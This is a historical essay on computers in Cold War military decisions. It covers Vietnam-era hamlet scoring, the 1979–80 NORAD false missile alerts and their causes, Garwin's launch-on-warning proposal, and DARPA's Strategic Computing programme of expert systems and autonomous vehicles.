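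The Tet offensive discredited the official optimism, but it was a poor test of the hamlet grades, which were not designed to warn of an attack. They rated rural hamlets, while the attackers mainly targeted cities, and a hamlet could have a working school and a quiet month while troops gathered elsewhere. American commanders had other evidence that an attack was coming, but they were more worried about Khe Sanh. The mistake was to treat a score for rural control as a measure of how close the enemy was to defeat.

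### Did a computer declare the war won?

In a well-known story, Pentagon officials fed all their data on the war into a computer and asked when the United States would win. The computer answered that the country had already won. Nextgov calls the story "first and foremost, a joke", and no known document supports it. The details vary. In the version that the military historian James Willbanks told in a television documentary, the officials asked in 1967, waited all weekend and learned that they had won in 1965. Harry Summers, an Army colonel, sets the story in 1969 in *Vietnam Lessons*, when the Nixon administration took office. In his version, the computer took only a moment and gave the year as 1964. Summers writes that the story "made the rounds" and gives no source.

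The nearest thing to evidence is a Wall Street Journal item of 27 October 1967, which reported that officials wanted a single "victory index" combining enemy infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Intelligence officials had tried to devise one and failed, and their superiors had told them to keep trying. Nextgov speculates that some version of the index might have peaked in the past, implying that the war was already won. That is possible, but the item suggests otherwise, because officials who could not agree on an index had none to run through the computer.

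Summers (1982) also made the argument seriously in *On Strategy*. He accepted that McNamara's systems analysis, which compared the costs and benefits of different options, was useful for preparing an army for war. He thought it was unsuited to fighting one, because an enemy reacts and much of what decides a war cannot be counted. Two leading analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, had written in 1971 that nobody had claimed their budgeting system could settle the crucial questions about Vietnam by itself. Summers called this disingenuous, but it is a fair defence of the budgeting system. It does not defend the hamlet grades, which McNamara had requested specifically to judge progress in the war.

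## The NORAD false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and proposals to launch on warning

In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers showed officers hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles, even though the satellites and radars had correctly detected no attack. In Vietnam, by contrast, computers had processed poor information correctly. Around the time of the false alerts, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed launching nuclear missiles on satellite data alone, and the general in charge of Strategic Air Command (SAC) told Congress that the United States had to keep launch on warning as an option.

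### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC headquarters and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him on board.

The reported missiles came from a simulation. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data flowed into the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. Borning describes a six-minute alert, perhaps because he used a different start or end point.

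Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) blames a technician. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Investigators tried for four months to reproduce this. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander admitted that they had failed and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

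Testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), later blamed lax test procedures for the 1979 alert. That criticism is fair whatever the exact fault was, because NORAD was running a simulated attack on computers connected to the real warning system. To fix this, NORAD opened a separate test site in September 1980. Before then, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), the system treated one simulated target as real during tests of a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast on 5 March. The radar was not yet operational, and NORAD only convened a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of alarm.

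The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alert and wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had informed America's leaders at the time particularly worried him. The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the reply was insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were not rare, and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

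### Twos in place of zeros

The next false alerts came from a different fault. On 28 May 1980 SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on the warning. A much longer alert followed on 3 June. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described it to Carter in a secret memo, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). The table combines his timings with details from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators whom the Armed Services Committee asked to investigate.

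| Time since the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 (2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC's screens show two submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screens show 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screens show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 more that have supposedly landed already |
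| 32 minutes | The Pentagon ends the Threat Assessment Conference |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Borning wrote that the officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, and other authors have repeated the figure. It may be the length of one stage of the alert, such as the discussion among the senior duty officers, but the whole alert lasted ten times as long.

NORAD then left its equipment running in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur so that engineers could find its source. Engineers had added a program that was supposed to recognise the error and stop it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred, the program missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. Campbell writes that NORAD had to hold another Threat Assessment Conference, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*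 (1980), written that day, reports that the officers kept the alert below that level.

Investigators traced all three incidents to a small computer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. It sent these messages constantly, even when nothing was happening, to show that the lines were working. The routine messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a 74175 chip failed, some of the zeros became twos. Hart and Goldwater found that the wrong digit was always a 2, although Borning describes the false numbers as random digits. The positions of the twos and the command posts that received them varied.

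Changing a single bit can turn a 0 into a 2, because in binary 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010. Engineers had known for decades how to catch such errors. In a parity check, the sender adds an extra bit so that the number of ones is always even. If one bit changes on the way, the count becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message. NORAD's messages had no such standard check. After the false alerts of June 1980, engineers added a parity check and a stronger error check. They also added a program to compare each finished message with the data that had gone into it, because a parity bit cannot reveal an error that happened before the sender calculated it.

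Press accounts emphasized that the chip cost 46 cents. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, although a contractor's later analysis identified it as the cause. The message design was also partly to blame, because chips often fail and a single wrong digit could turn a report of no missiles into a report of 200. NORAD's officers also had no display of the messages their computer was sending out.

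### Who was woken at three in the morning?

The former CIA director Robert Gates told the best-known story about these alerts. In his account, Colonel Odom woke his boss Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say it was a false alarm. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979.

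The date is doubtful. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the November alert came shortly before nine in the morning. The June alert began at 2:26 a.m., and Odom was on the conference call that night. The figure of 2,200 also looks very much like an error from a chip that turned zeros into twos. Gates, or Brzezinski himself, may have combined the two incidents.

### How the officers knew

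The four main command posts did not depend entirely on NORAD's computer, because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, also sent data directly to them. Their displays showed these reports beside NORAD's processed figures. On 3 June, NORAD's figures showed hundreds of missiles when the sensors had reported none. SAC officers also telephoned NORAD, whose own screens were clear because its data travelled by another route.

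The false numbers did not make sense either. They jumped around instead of building up as they would in a real attack, and SAC and the Pentagon saw different attacks. The Pentagon's displays showed 220 missiles as having already landed, which officers could check without a computer. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts*, his second memo to Carter, that the officers recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes.

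This safeguard was incomplete because data from the other radars, including the BMEWS network for detecting intercontinental missiles, went only to NORAD. When SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles attributed to BMEWS, SAC officers could compare the display with satellite data but had to ask NORAD what the radars had detected.

Some of the procedures worked badly. The Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the rules required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off whenever such a conference was called, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" once the officers had decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come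 first.

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, however unlikely. Brown defended this, arguing that starting engines was routine in training and could be undone in minutes, while bombers caught on the ground would be lost. After June, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, under most conditions. The command posts also kept telephone lines permanently open to one another so that a person could overrule a false display at once.

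The Mount Hebo alarm of 3 October 1979 was harder to dismiss, because the radar itself had reported a missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski later that day, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system", which meant only that the radar seemed to be working properly. The duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. He considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing without an impact. The system had misidentified the object it detected, as had happened with the moon over Thule.

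### "Nowhere near" launching

Borning concluded that in all these incidents the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. People had to judge the warning before anyone could act on it, and the procedures gave them enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. Dual phenomenology also required them to wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm the warning. Hart and Goldwater agreed. After bomber crews started their engines, many more steps, all under senior officials, remained before a nuclear strike.

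Officers also had plenty of practice with puzzling signals, so they were unlikely to panic at a new one. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences, about seven a day, and another 147 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. They called only four Threat Assessment Conferences.

But practice of this kind can also make people slow to believe a real warning. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. He was more worried in private than his public reassurances suggested. He wrote that the incidents further weakened his confidence in the computer system, that he considered the situation "very serious", and that the Pentagon should make its repairs with minimal publicity.

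According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials were too quick to blame cheap chips and wrong tapes when the command system itself had design problems. He argues that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the officers might have been more nervous and launched bombers or worse. Borning also worried about false alerts during a crisis, and about how the Soviet Union would respond to them. On 3 June about 100 B-52 crews started their engines, and Soviet intelligence may have noticed. Pentagon officials said Soviet readiness had not visibly risen, but Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked whether alerts on the two sides could set each other off.

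Borning is right about these nights, and Sagan's objection does not really contradict him. It does count against Brown's claim that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action. The officers caught every false alert in peacetime, when few people expected a war, but that is little evidence of how they would do during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

### The 1977 network exercise

Orders and reports also have to get through, and the military's computer network was unreliable. In a 1977 exercise, attempts to use the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which linked the computers of the main American commands, succeeded 38 percent of the time. Three independent attempts would have given a user about a 76 percent chance of getting through, but the failures probably had common causes, such as overloaded computers, so retrying would have helped less.

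The 38 percent was measured during an exercise, when nobody was attacking the network, and the result was available to anyone in the Pentagon who planned to rely on computers in a nuclear war. It does not give the chance that a launch order would have reached the missile crews, because launch orders had their own channels.

NORAD had to use the same family of equipment. Its main computers were Honeywell machines designed in the mid-1960s, mostly for batch processing, in which a computer works through jobs in sequence, a method better suited to payrolls than to missile warning. NORAD's system was conceived in 1968 and came into service only in 1979. Hart and Goldwater blamed federal purchasing rules. They said the rules treated a warning computer like one for keeping leave records and made it likely to be obsolete by the time it arrived. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office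 (GAO) disagreed, finding nothing in the purchasing laws that would hold up the replacements. In the abstract of the same audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO recommended releasing NORAD from any requirement to use the worldwide network's equipment and software, which were not adequate for missile warning.

### Why planners wanted the option anyway

Launch on warning appealed to planners because more accurate missiles were making silos easier to destroy. The older American Titan II reportedly landed within 1,300 metres of its target half the time, while the Minuteman III landed within 280 metres. Soviet missiles had improved similarly.

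The United States could have retaliated from its submarines even after losing every silo, but its doctrine required that submarines, bombers and land-based missiles each be able to retaliate. The Soviet Union kept more of its weapons on land, so it had a stronger reason to fire early.

General Richard Ellis of SAC defended launch on warning to Congress as a deterrent. He testified that it was an option "we have and must maintain", because an enemy could not be certain that the United States would not use it. A Soviet planner considering a surprise attack would have to allow that his warheads might hit empty silos. On this view, the threat deters an attack without anyone carrying it out, and maintaining it has no drawbacks in peacetime.

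But the threat is only believable if the United States can launch that fast. This requires plans, quick communications and practised crews, all of which also make a mistaken launch possible. Borning noted that a government would probably activate such a policy only in a crisis, because it would not trust the sensors enough to keep the policy active all the time. It would then be relying on those sensors when false warnings were most dangerous.

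### Garwin's fifty missiles

Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on defence, published his plan in the winter of 1979–80, between the November and June alerts. He wanted the United States to build a system that could launch missiles under attack, but to switch it on only if American submarines became vulnerable.

Under Garwin's proposal, the United States would launch about 50 Minuteman III missiles if several infrared satellites detected a massive attack, without waiting for radar confirmation or the first explosions. The decision process would be entirely predetermined, so the president, or whoever had taken his place, would only have to judge whether a massive attack was really under way. The missiles would fly unarmed, and their warheads would arm only if they received an encrypted command in flight. Garwin also considered launching the missiles armed, either with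 a command that could disarm them or with no way to disarm them.

The unarmed version is clever because it lets the Americans launch on warning but wait for explosions before deciding whether to arm the warheads. Suppose Soviet missiles appear to take off at minute 0, the American ones follow at minute 10, and each flight takes 30 minutes. The Soviet warheads should land at minute 30 and the American ones at minute 40. If nothing has landed by minute 30, the Americans know the alarm was false and do not send the arming command.

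### Accidental launch, calculated

Garwin thought his system would be no more likely to launch by accident than the existing one. He asked how often random electrical noise, such as lightning, might imitate the 20-digit code that fired a missile. He expected fewer than one stray signal a year to even resemble a code, but assumed 1,000 a minute for the sake of argument.

A 20-digit code has 10²⁰ possible values. At 1,000 signals a minute, the missiles would receive about 526 million a year, so the chance of a match in any year is about five in a trillion. A match would take 190 billion years on average, more than ten times the age of the universe.

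Garwin estimated that the risk would shorten the average person's life by less than 0.1 seconds. If an accidental launch would kill everyone, a person with 35 years left to live faces 35 times the yearly chance of an accident, and would lose 17.5 years on average if one happened. The expected loss is therefore a tenth of a second. A newborn with 70 years ahead would lose about 0.4 seconds. Garwin's figure is about right, and his actual design was safer still, since it needed one code to fire the missile and another to arm the warhead.

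Garwin's calculation covers noise that happens to look like an order, but not officials sending the real code because they wrongly believe that the country is under attack. If the chance of that is only one in a million each year, it is about 190,000 times the risk Garwin calculated, and the person with 35 years left loses more than five hours instead of a tenth of a second. At one in a thousand, the loss is over seven months. Nobody knows the true chance, but a longer code would not reduce it, because the officials sending the order have the right code.

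Garwin knew that a false indication from the sensors could lead to a launch. He wrote that he hoped this would never happen, and he gave the possibility as a reason to send only 50 missiles, all unarmed. His mistake was to give a precise number for the part of the risk that was easy to calculate while offering only hope about false warnings, which were harder to calculate.

One of Borning's two objections to the rest of the plan was that Garwin gave up dual phenomenology by relying on infrared alone. Several infrared satellites can back each other up if one breaks, but the same false signal may register as a burning rocket on all of them. Hart and Goldwater wrote that other phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, give similar infrared readings. In Garwin's favour, a mass attack would be much harder to imitate than a single launch.

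Borning also pointed out that Soviet radars would detect 50 incoming missiles but could not show that they were unarmed. Soviet commanders would then face the problem that Garwin's plan was meant to solve, except that the missiles would be real. Even if the Americans realised their mistake and never armed the warheads, the Soviet Union might already have fired. This is the plan's most serious flaw, because it removes most of the benefit of waiting until minute 30.

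The arming command also had to work in the middle of a nuclear war. If Soviet warheads had destroyed the transmitters, the American missiles would land without exploding. Launching the missiles armed, with a command to disarm them, would solve that problem but create a worse one. If the link failed during a false alarm, nuclear warheads would explode in the Soviet Union.

Garwin's system would probably not have launched in June 1980 if it took its data straight from the satellites, because the fault was in a later part of the warning system and the satellites showed nothing. If it had used the processed messages that reached SAC, it would have received a report of 2,020 missiles. In both 1979 and 1980, the officers caught the error partly by noticing things that nobody had told them to look for. A predetermined process can check only for the kinds of strange data that its designers have thought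 of. Hart and Goldwater had the same doubt about the officers' checklists, which could not cover every possible scenario.

### The debate of 1983 to 1987

The Reagan administration wanted to deploy a large new missile, the MX, but had trouble finding a place where Soviet missiles could not destroy it. In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, reported on the alternatives. The administration then proposed to put the MX in existing Minuteman silos, even though the search had started because those silos were vulnerable.

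When senators asked about this in May, Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeatedly answered that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". Vessey added that the Soviets could not be sure that the United States would ride one out. But when senators asked directly whether the country was moving toward launching under attack, both men refused to say. The ambiguity was useful for deterrence, but it also let the administration defend an expensive missile by pointing to a policy it would not admit to having, without having to explain how reliable the warning would need to be.

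Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who had also worked at the Pentagon, told Congress that official statements were a poor guide to what the forces would do. "At present, we are operationally geared for launch on warning," he testified. The usual explanation was about silos, but Blair thought the military planned to act while its command system was intact because it had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and still coordinate a response. He considered the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify relying on it so heavily. His testimony and Ellis's are compatible, since an option that the military trains for and expects to need can become the plan without anyone announcing it. The Soviet Union dealt with the same fear of losing its command posts by building Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation.

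An opponent of launch on warning sued in the federal district court in San Francisco. In *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, he argued that the secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He said this was unlawful because it took away Congress's power to declare war and handed the president's powers to subordinates, since the president would have no time to decide. The case was still open when Borning wrote about it in 1987. According to Hays, American war plans still contain elements of launch on warning.

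The claim about the president's time was strong, but the time needed to reach him was only part of the difficulty. After the false alarm of October 1979, Odom assured Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have put him and Carter on the line instantly. But he wrote that they would then have had "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

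## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

Three years after NORAD's false alerts of June 1980, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, set out to build computers that could cope with the unexpected. Its plan, *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, promised "machine intelligence technology" at a cost of about $600 million over the first five years. DARPA planned to demonstrate the technology in a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle.

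Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest history of the programme. DARPA commissioned their research but withdrew funding before they finished, and they never got complete access to the agency's records.

### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA opened its case for Strategic Computing with the failure of one side's computerised radar in a recent conflict, which it did not name. The radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre, but the other side had the same radar and found a way to beat it. Four aircraft approached in a group and turned off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them and lost them all. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars, which took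 several days even when they rushed.

DARPA concluded that computers with inflexible logic were of limited value when battles were becoming harder to predict. It took this as a reason to build more intelligent machines, though it could also be a reason to leave unpredictable decisions to people. The agency put much of its hope in expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the software that applies them, so someone can add a rule without rewriting the rest. It can also list the rules behind a recommendation, which lets the user check its reasoning.

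In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman objected to the programme on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists worried about military reliance on computers. They argued that AI programs, like all other programs, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not anticipate. They opposed using AI programs for decisions with potentially devastating consequences, and thought DARPA was encouraging a false sense of security.

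DARPA's answer, as far as its plan gives one, was that people could change the rules quickly. But somebody has to see a trick before writing a rule against it, so this would help only from the second raid on. It may also save less time than DARPA hoped. Part of the delay with the radar came from testing the new software, and a crew that adds a rule while under attack has little chance to test it. The critics were right about this. Designers easily miss things, as they had with the moon over Thule. The critics' argument is weaker against machines that only give advice, which is most of what DARPA proposed. However, DARPA did mention missile defence as an extreme case where almost everything might have to be automatic.

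### A timetable for discoveries

DARPA wanted military needs to "pull" the research. Its planners started with an application, such as a vehicle that drives itself, and listed the abilities it would require, such as vision. From these they worked out which computers, and then which chips, they would need. They drew up charts that scheduled each advance in time for a demonstration that depended on it. The table shows the dates they set for two of the abilities.

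| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences using 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise |
| 1989 | | 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise |
| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences using 10,000 words from any speaker, in moderate noise |

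This is a sensible way to schedule work when engineers know how to do each step, but several of these steps required discoveries. DARPA partly recognised this. It expected to change the plan as the technology developed, and it budgeted only the first three years, at $295 million in total.

The two men behind the programme disagreed about whether to promise particular machines. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought research was too uncertain for that. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would not pay for a general "technology base" without such promises, and his version got the funding. According to the Good Science Project, which studies research funding, people at the time thought Kahn's version could not win support in Washington.

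Clinton Kelly, who was responsible for the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. He found their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected strongly, and he settled on a compromise. The researchers still thought it too hard, although Kelly thought it too easy, so the schedule was overconfident even by the evidence available at the time.

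The applications also started too early to use much of the research. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, won its contract in August 1984. Some of the researchers who were to supply the vehicle's vision software had no contracts until a year later, and three more joined only in 1986. By then Martin Marietta had already demonstrated the vehicle twice, using mostly off-the-shelf equipment.

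### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA imagined a vehicle that could travel up to 50 kilometres across country, plan its route from a digital map, avoid obstacles and report what it found when it arrived. It would drive at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, the planners estimated that navigation would take about 6,500 rules and that the computer would have to apply, or "fire", 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and fired only 50 to 100 a second, so the vehicle needed one about 70 to 140 times faster.

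Vision was even further behind. One university robot could find its way down a corridor, but it needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. It would have needed a computer about 1,300 times faster to do the same work at walking pace, and 15,000 times faster at 60 kilometres an hour, and open country is much more complicated than a corridor. DARPA also wanted all the vehicle's computers to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

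Martin Marietta built an autonomous vehicle with eight wheels and a fibreglass body, ten feet high. In May 1985 it followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a little slower than walking pace. The test rules allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance, and it used its vision system to steer for 870 metres. DARPA claimed that no earlier autonomous vehicle had reached even a hundredth of that speed.

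The vehicle made real progress in under three years. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, four more than its target for that year, and reached a top speed of 20. It could steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to eight kilometres an hour. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, had used it for the first cross-country drive by an autonomous vehicle on a route it had chosen itself. It avoided gullies, bushes and steep slopes along the way.

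But the vision system's performance varied from day to day. Low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road surface caused errors, as did shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles. The University of Maryland, which supplied the road-following software, wrote one program after another. The first sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second relied on the ground being flat, so it failed on hills. The third could handle hills but not curves, and the fourth could handle curves but ran too slowly for the onboard computers.

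A faster computer would have helped with the fourth program, but the engineers would still have had to work out which program to use on which road. Roland and Shiman report that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University still thought in 1991 that no single system could handle every kind of road.

Frequent demonstrations made things worse. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time to try the researchers' riskier ideas. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, was on a panel that reviewed the project the day after the November 1987 demonstration, and he called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle and generally had little use for this one.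 One officer, who misunderstood the experiment, complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target.

### The Pilot's Associate

The second application, the Pilot's Associate, would put a computer between a pilot and his aircraft, including its weapons. DARPA argued that pilots in combat had more data, switches and knobs than they could handle. The system would take over routine work, detect early signs of a malfunction and pass on tactics from more experienced pilots. It would communicate with the pilot by speech. It would also act on its own if the pilot had arranged this beforehand, for example by adjusting the controls after damage to a wing.

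Roland and Shiman give the simplest example of a spoken weapons command, in which the pilot says "Fire!" and the computer turns the word into a launch signal. The computer must first recognise the word correctly, and DARPA expected cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels, a face mask that distorted the pilot's voice, acceleration of several times gravity and the stress of combat. Engineers therefore planned for a vocabulary of only about 50 words. A computer that recognised 99 commands out of 100 might be good enough for changing a radio channel, but a pilot would probably want to confirm a missile launch by hand, losing some of the time the computer had saved.

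The Air Force wanted this machine much more than the Army wanted the vehicle. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million to develop a version for air combat and McDonnell $8.8 million to develop one for ground attack. The companies were willing to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for a new fighter. The design had five expert systems, which planned the mission, monitored the aircraft, assessed the situation, advised on tactics and communicated with the pilot.

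In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. According to the Good Science Project, the computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. At that rate, advice that a pilot needed within ten seconds would have taken a minute. The engineers expected faster computers to fix this. That was reasonable, since they needed only a sixfold improvement and had not yet used the fastest machines available.

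The Pilot's Associate also had problems that had little to do with speed. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the system infer what the pilot was trying to do and give him more consistent advice. They had less success getting it to recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where these would put the aircraft. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service.

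Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who worked on the project for the Air Force, wrote that year that it "often needed nonexistent technology" and that engineers lacked good methods for checking that such a system worked correctly. They did not consider the project a failure, because DARPA had wanted the application to show researchers what was missing. This fairly describes DARPA's method, but almost no project could fail by that standard.

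### Battle management at Pearl Harbor

DARPA described a system that would suggest to the commander of a carrier group what the enemy might intend and rank the possibilities by likelihood. It would then propose courses of action, simulate the outcome of each and explain which looked best. Once the commander had chosen one, the system would write the operation plan, and it would revise its own rules after each phase of the battle. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules.

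The Navy's project started much more modestly. In 1985 the developers installed computers in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The computers received the same data as the headquarters, but the developers isolated them so that a mistake could not affect the fleet. Experienced officers tried out each version and told the developers what to change. The first expert system arrived in June 1986. It monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped the staff decide which to assign where. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, the staff could finish some tasks in as little as 90 minutes instead of 15 hours. Roland and Shiman consider the Pearl Harbor project the most successful of the original applications.

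Another version went to sea in 1986, although it could not yet operate in real time. Many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they tested their software on invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year. The project followed on from ZOG, an earlier system for running an aircraft carrier. Keith Uncapher, a computer scientist who had urged the AI pioneer Allen Newell to work on applications, once asked Newell how much AI there was in ZOG. Newell said, "None." Roland and Shiman attribute this answer to a common attitude among AI purists, who stop calling something AI once people have a use for it.

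Newell's answer is also a reason for caution about the results at Pearl Harbor. The officers there could check the computer's answers because they already knew how to do the job by hand and had the time. Saving them 13 hours was valuable, but it is not evidence that a computer could work out an enemy's intentions.

### Why expert systems did not scale

DARPA hoped to have expert systems with 30,000 rules, firing 12,000 a second, by the end of the programme. It also wanted a general-purpose version, into which developers could load knowledge about aircraft, ships or anything else. It hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Teknowledge's software was late and could not combine different programs, although the company had promised that it would. IntelliCorp's researchers solved separate parts of the problem, but their solutions did not fit together. Both companies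 went back to writing custom systems for individual customers.

Developing the rules was a bigger obstacle here than computer speed. Someone had to get each rule from a human expert and write it down, which DARPA itself called the most time-consuming part of building an expert system. New rules can also conflict with old ones. A system with 2,000 rules has about two million pairs of rules, while one with 30,000 has about 450 million. Most pairs never affect each other, but checking them all would take about 225 times as much work in the larger system.

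Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to organise rules so that a system could grow and remain understandable. In 1987 he had described DARPA's goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the number in the 1983 plan.

Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, doubted that expert systems rested on any general principle. He thought they succeeded because programmers narrowed the problem and then wrote clever software for it. If he was right, a good program for diagnosing diseases was little evidence that anyone could write one for air combat. Schwartz told both companies to expect no more money after their current contracts. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found both and had done as much as anyone to promote expert systems, later accepted that the first generation was narrow and brittle.

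Some of this was visible in 1983. DARPA wrote that methods for mechanising "practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge" had matured and were finding wide use. But the successes it listed were in specialist tasks such as medical diagnosis, analysing measurements from oil wells and maintaining locomotives. These real successes supported the claim about expert knowledge but not the one about common sense, which a vehicle or a pilot's assistant would need much more.

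### What worked, and how long it took

Speech recognition kept to its timetable. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman report that by the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, as planned. DARPA had earlier made the opposite mistake of expecting too little, when it withdrew all its support for speech recognition in 1976 because progress seemed too slow.

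The methods that worked relied on statistics. Hidden Markov models estimated how likely a recorded sound was to match a particular speech sound, and other statistics showed which words tended to follow one another. These word statistics helped distinguish "right" from "write", which sound the same, because people say "turn right" far more often than "turn write". The results were still not good enough for giving orders in battle. A system that gets 90 percent of words right will get a ten-word sentence completely right only about 35 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

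DARPA also invested wisely in parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. It expected single processors to become at most 20 to 30 percent faster each year, and at that rate they would take 26 to 38 years to become a thousand times faster. The programme therefore supported parallel machines such as the Connection Machine and Carnegie Mellon's Warp, which Intel later helped to miniaturise. Present-day AI also depends on chips that do many calculations at once.

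But more computing power did little to improve computer vision in the 1980s. Although the machines could process the images, nobody had written software that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person. The planners, like Garwin with his launch codes, had put precise numbers on the part of the problem they could calculate.

The programme's best-known success is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped American forces plan the transport of troops and equipment during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI, but this claim deserves some caution because DARPA was assessing its own work. Transport scheduling suits an imperfect program because planners can check a schedule before anything moves.

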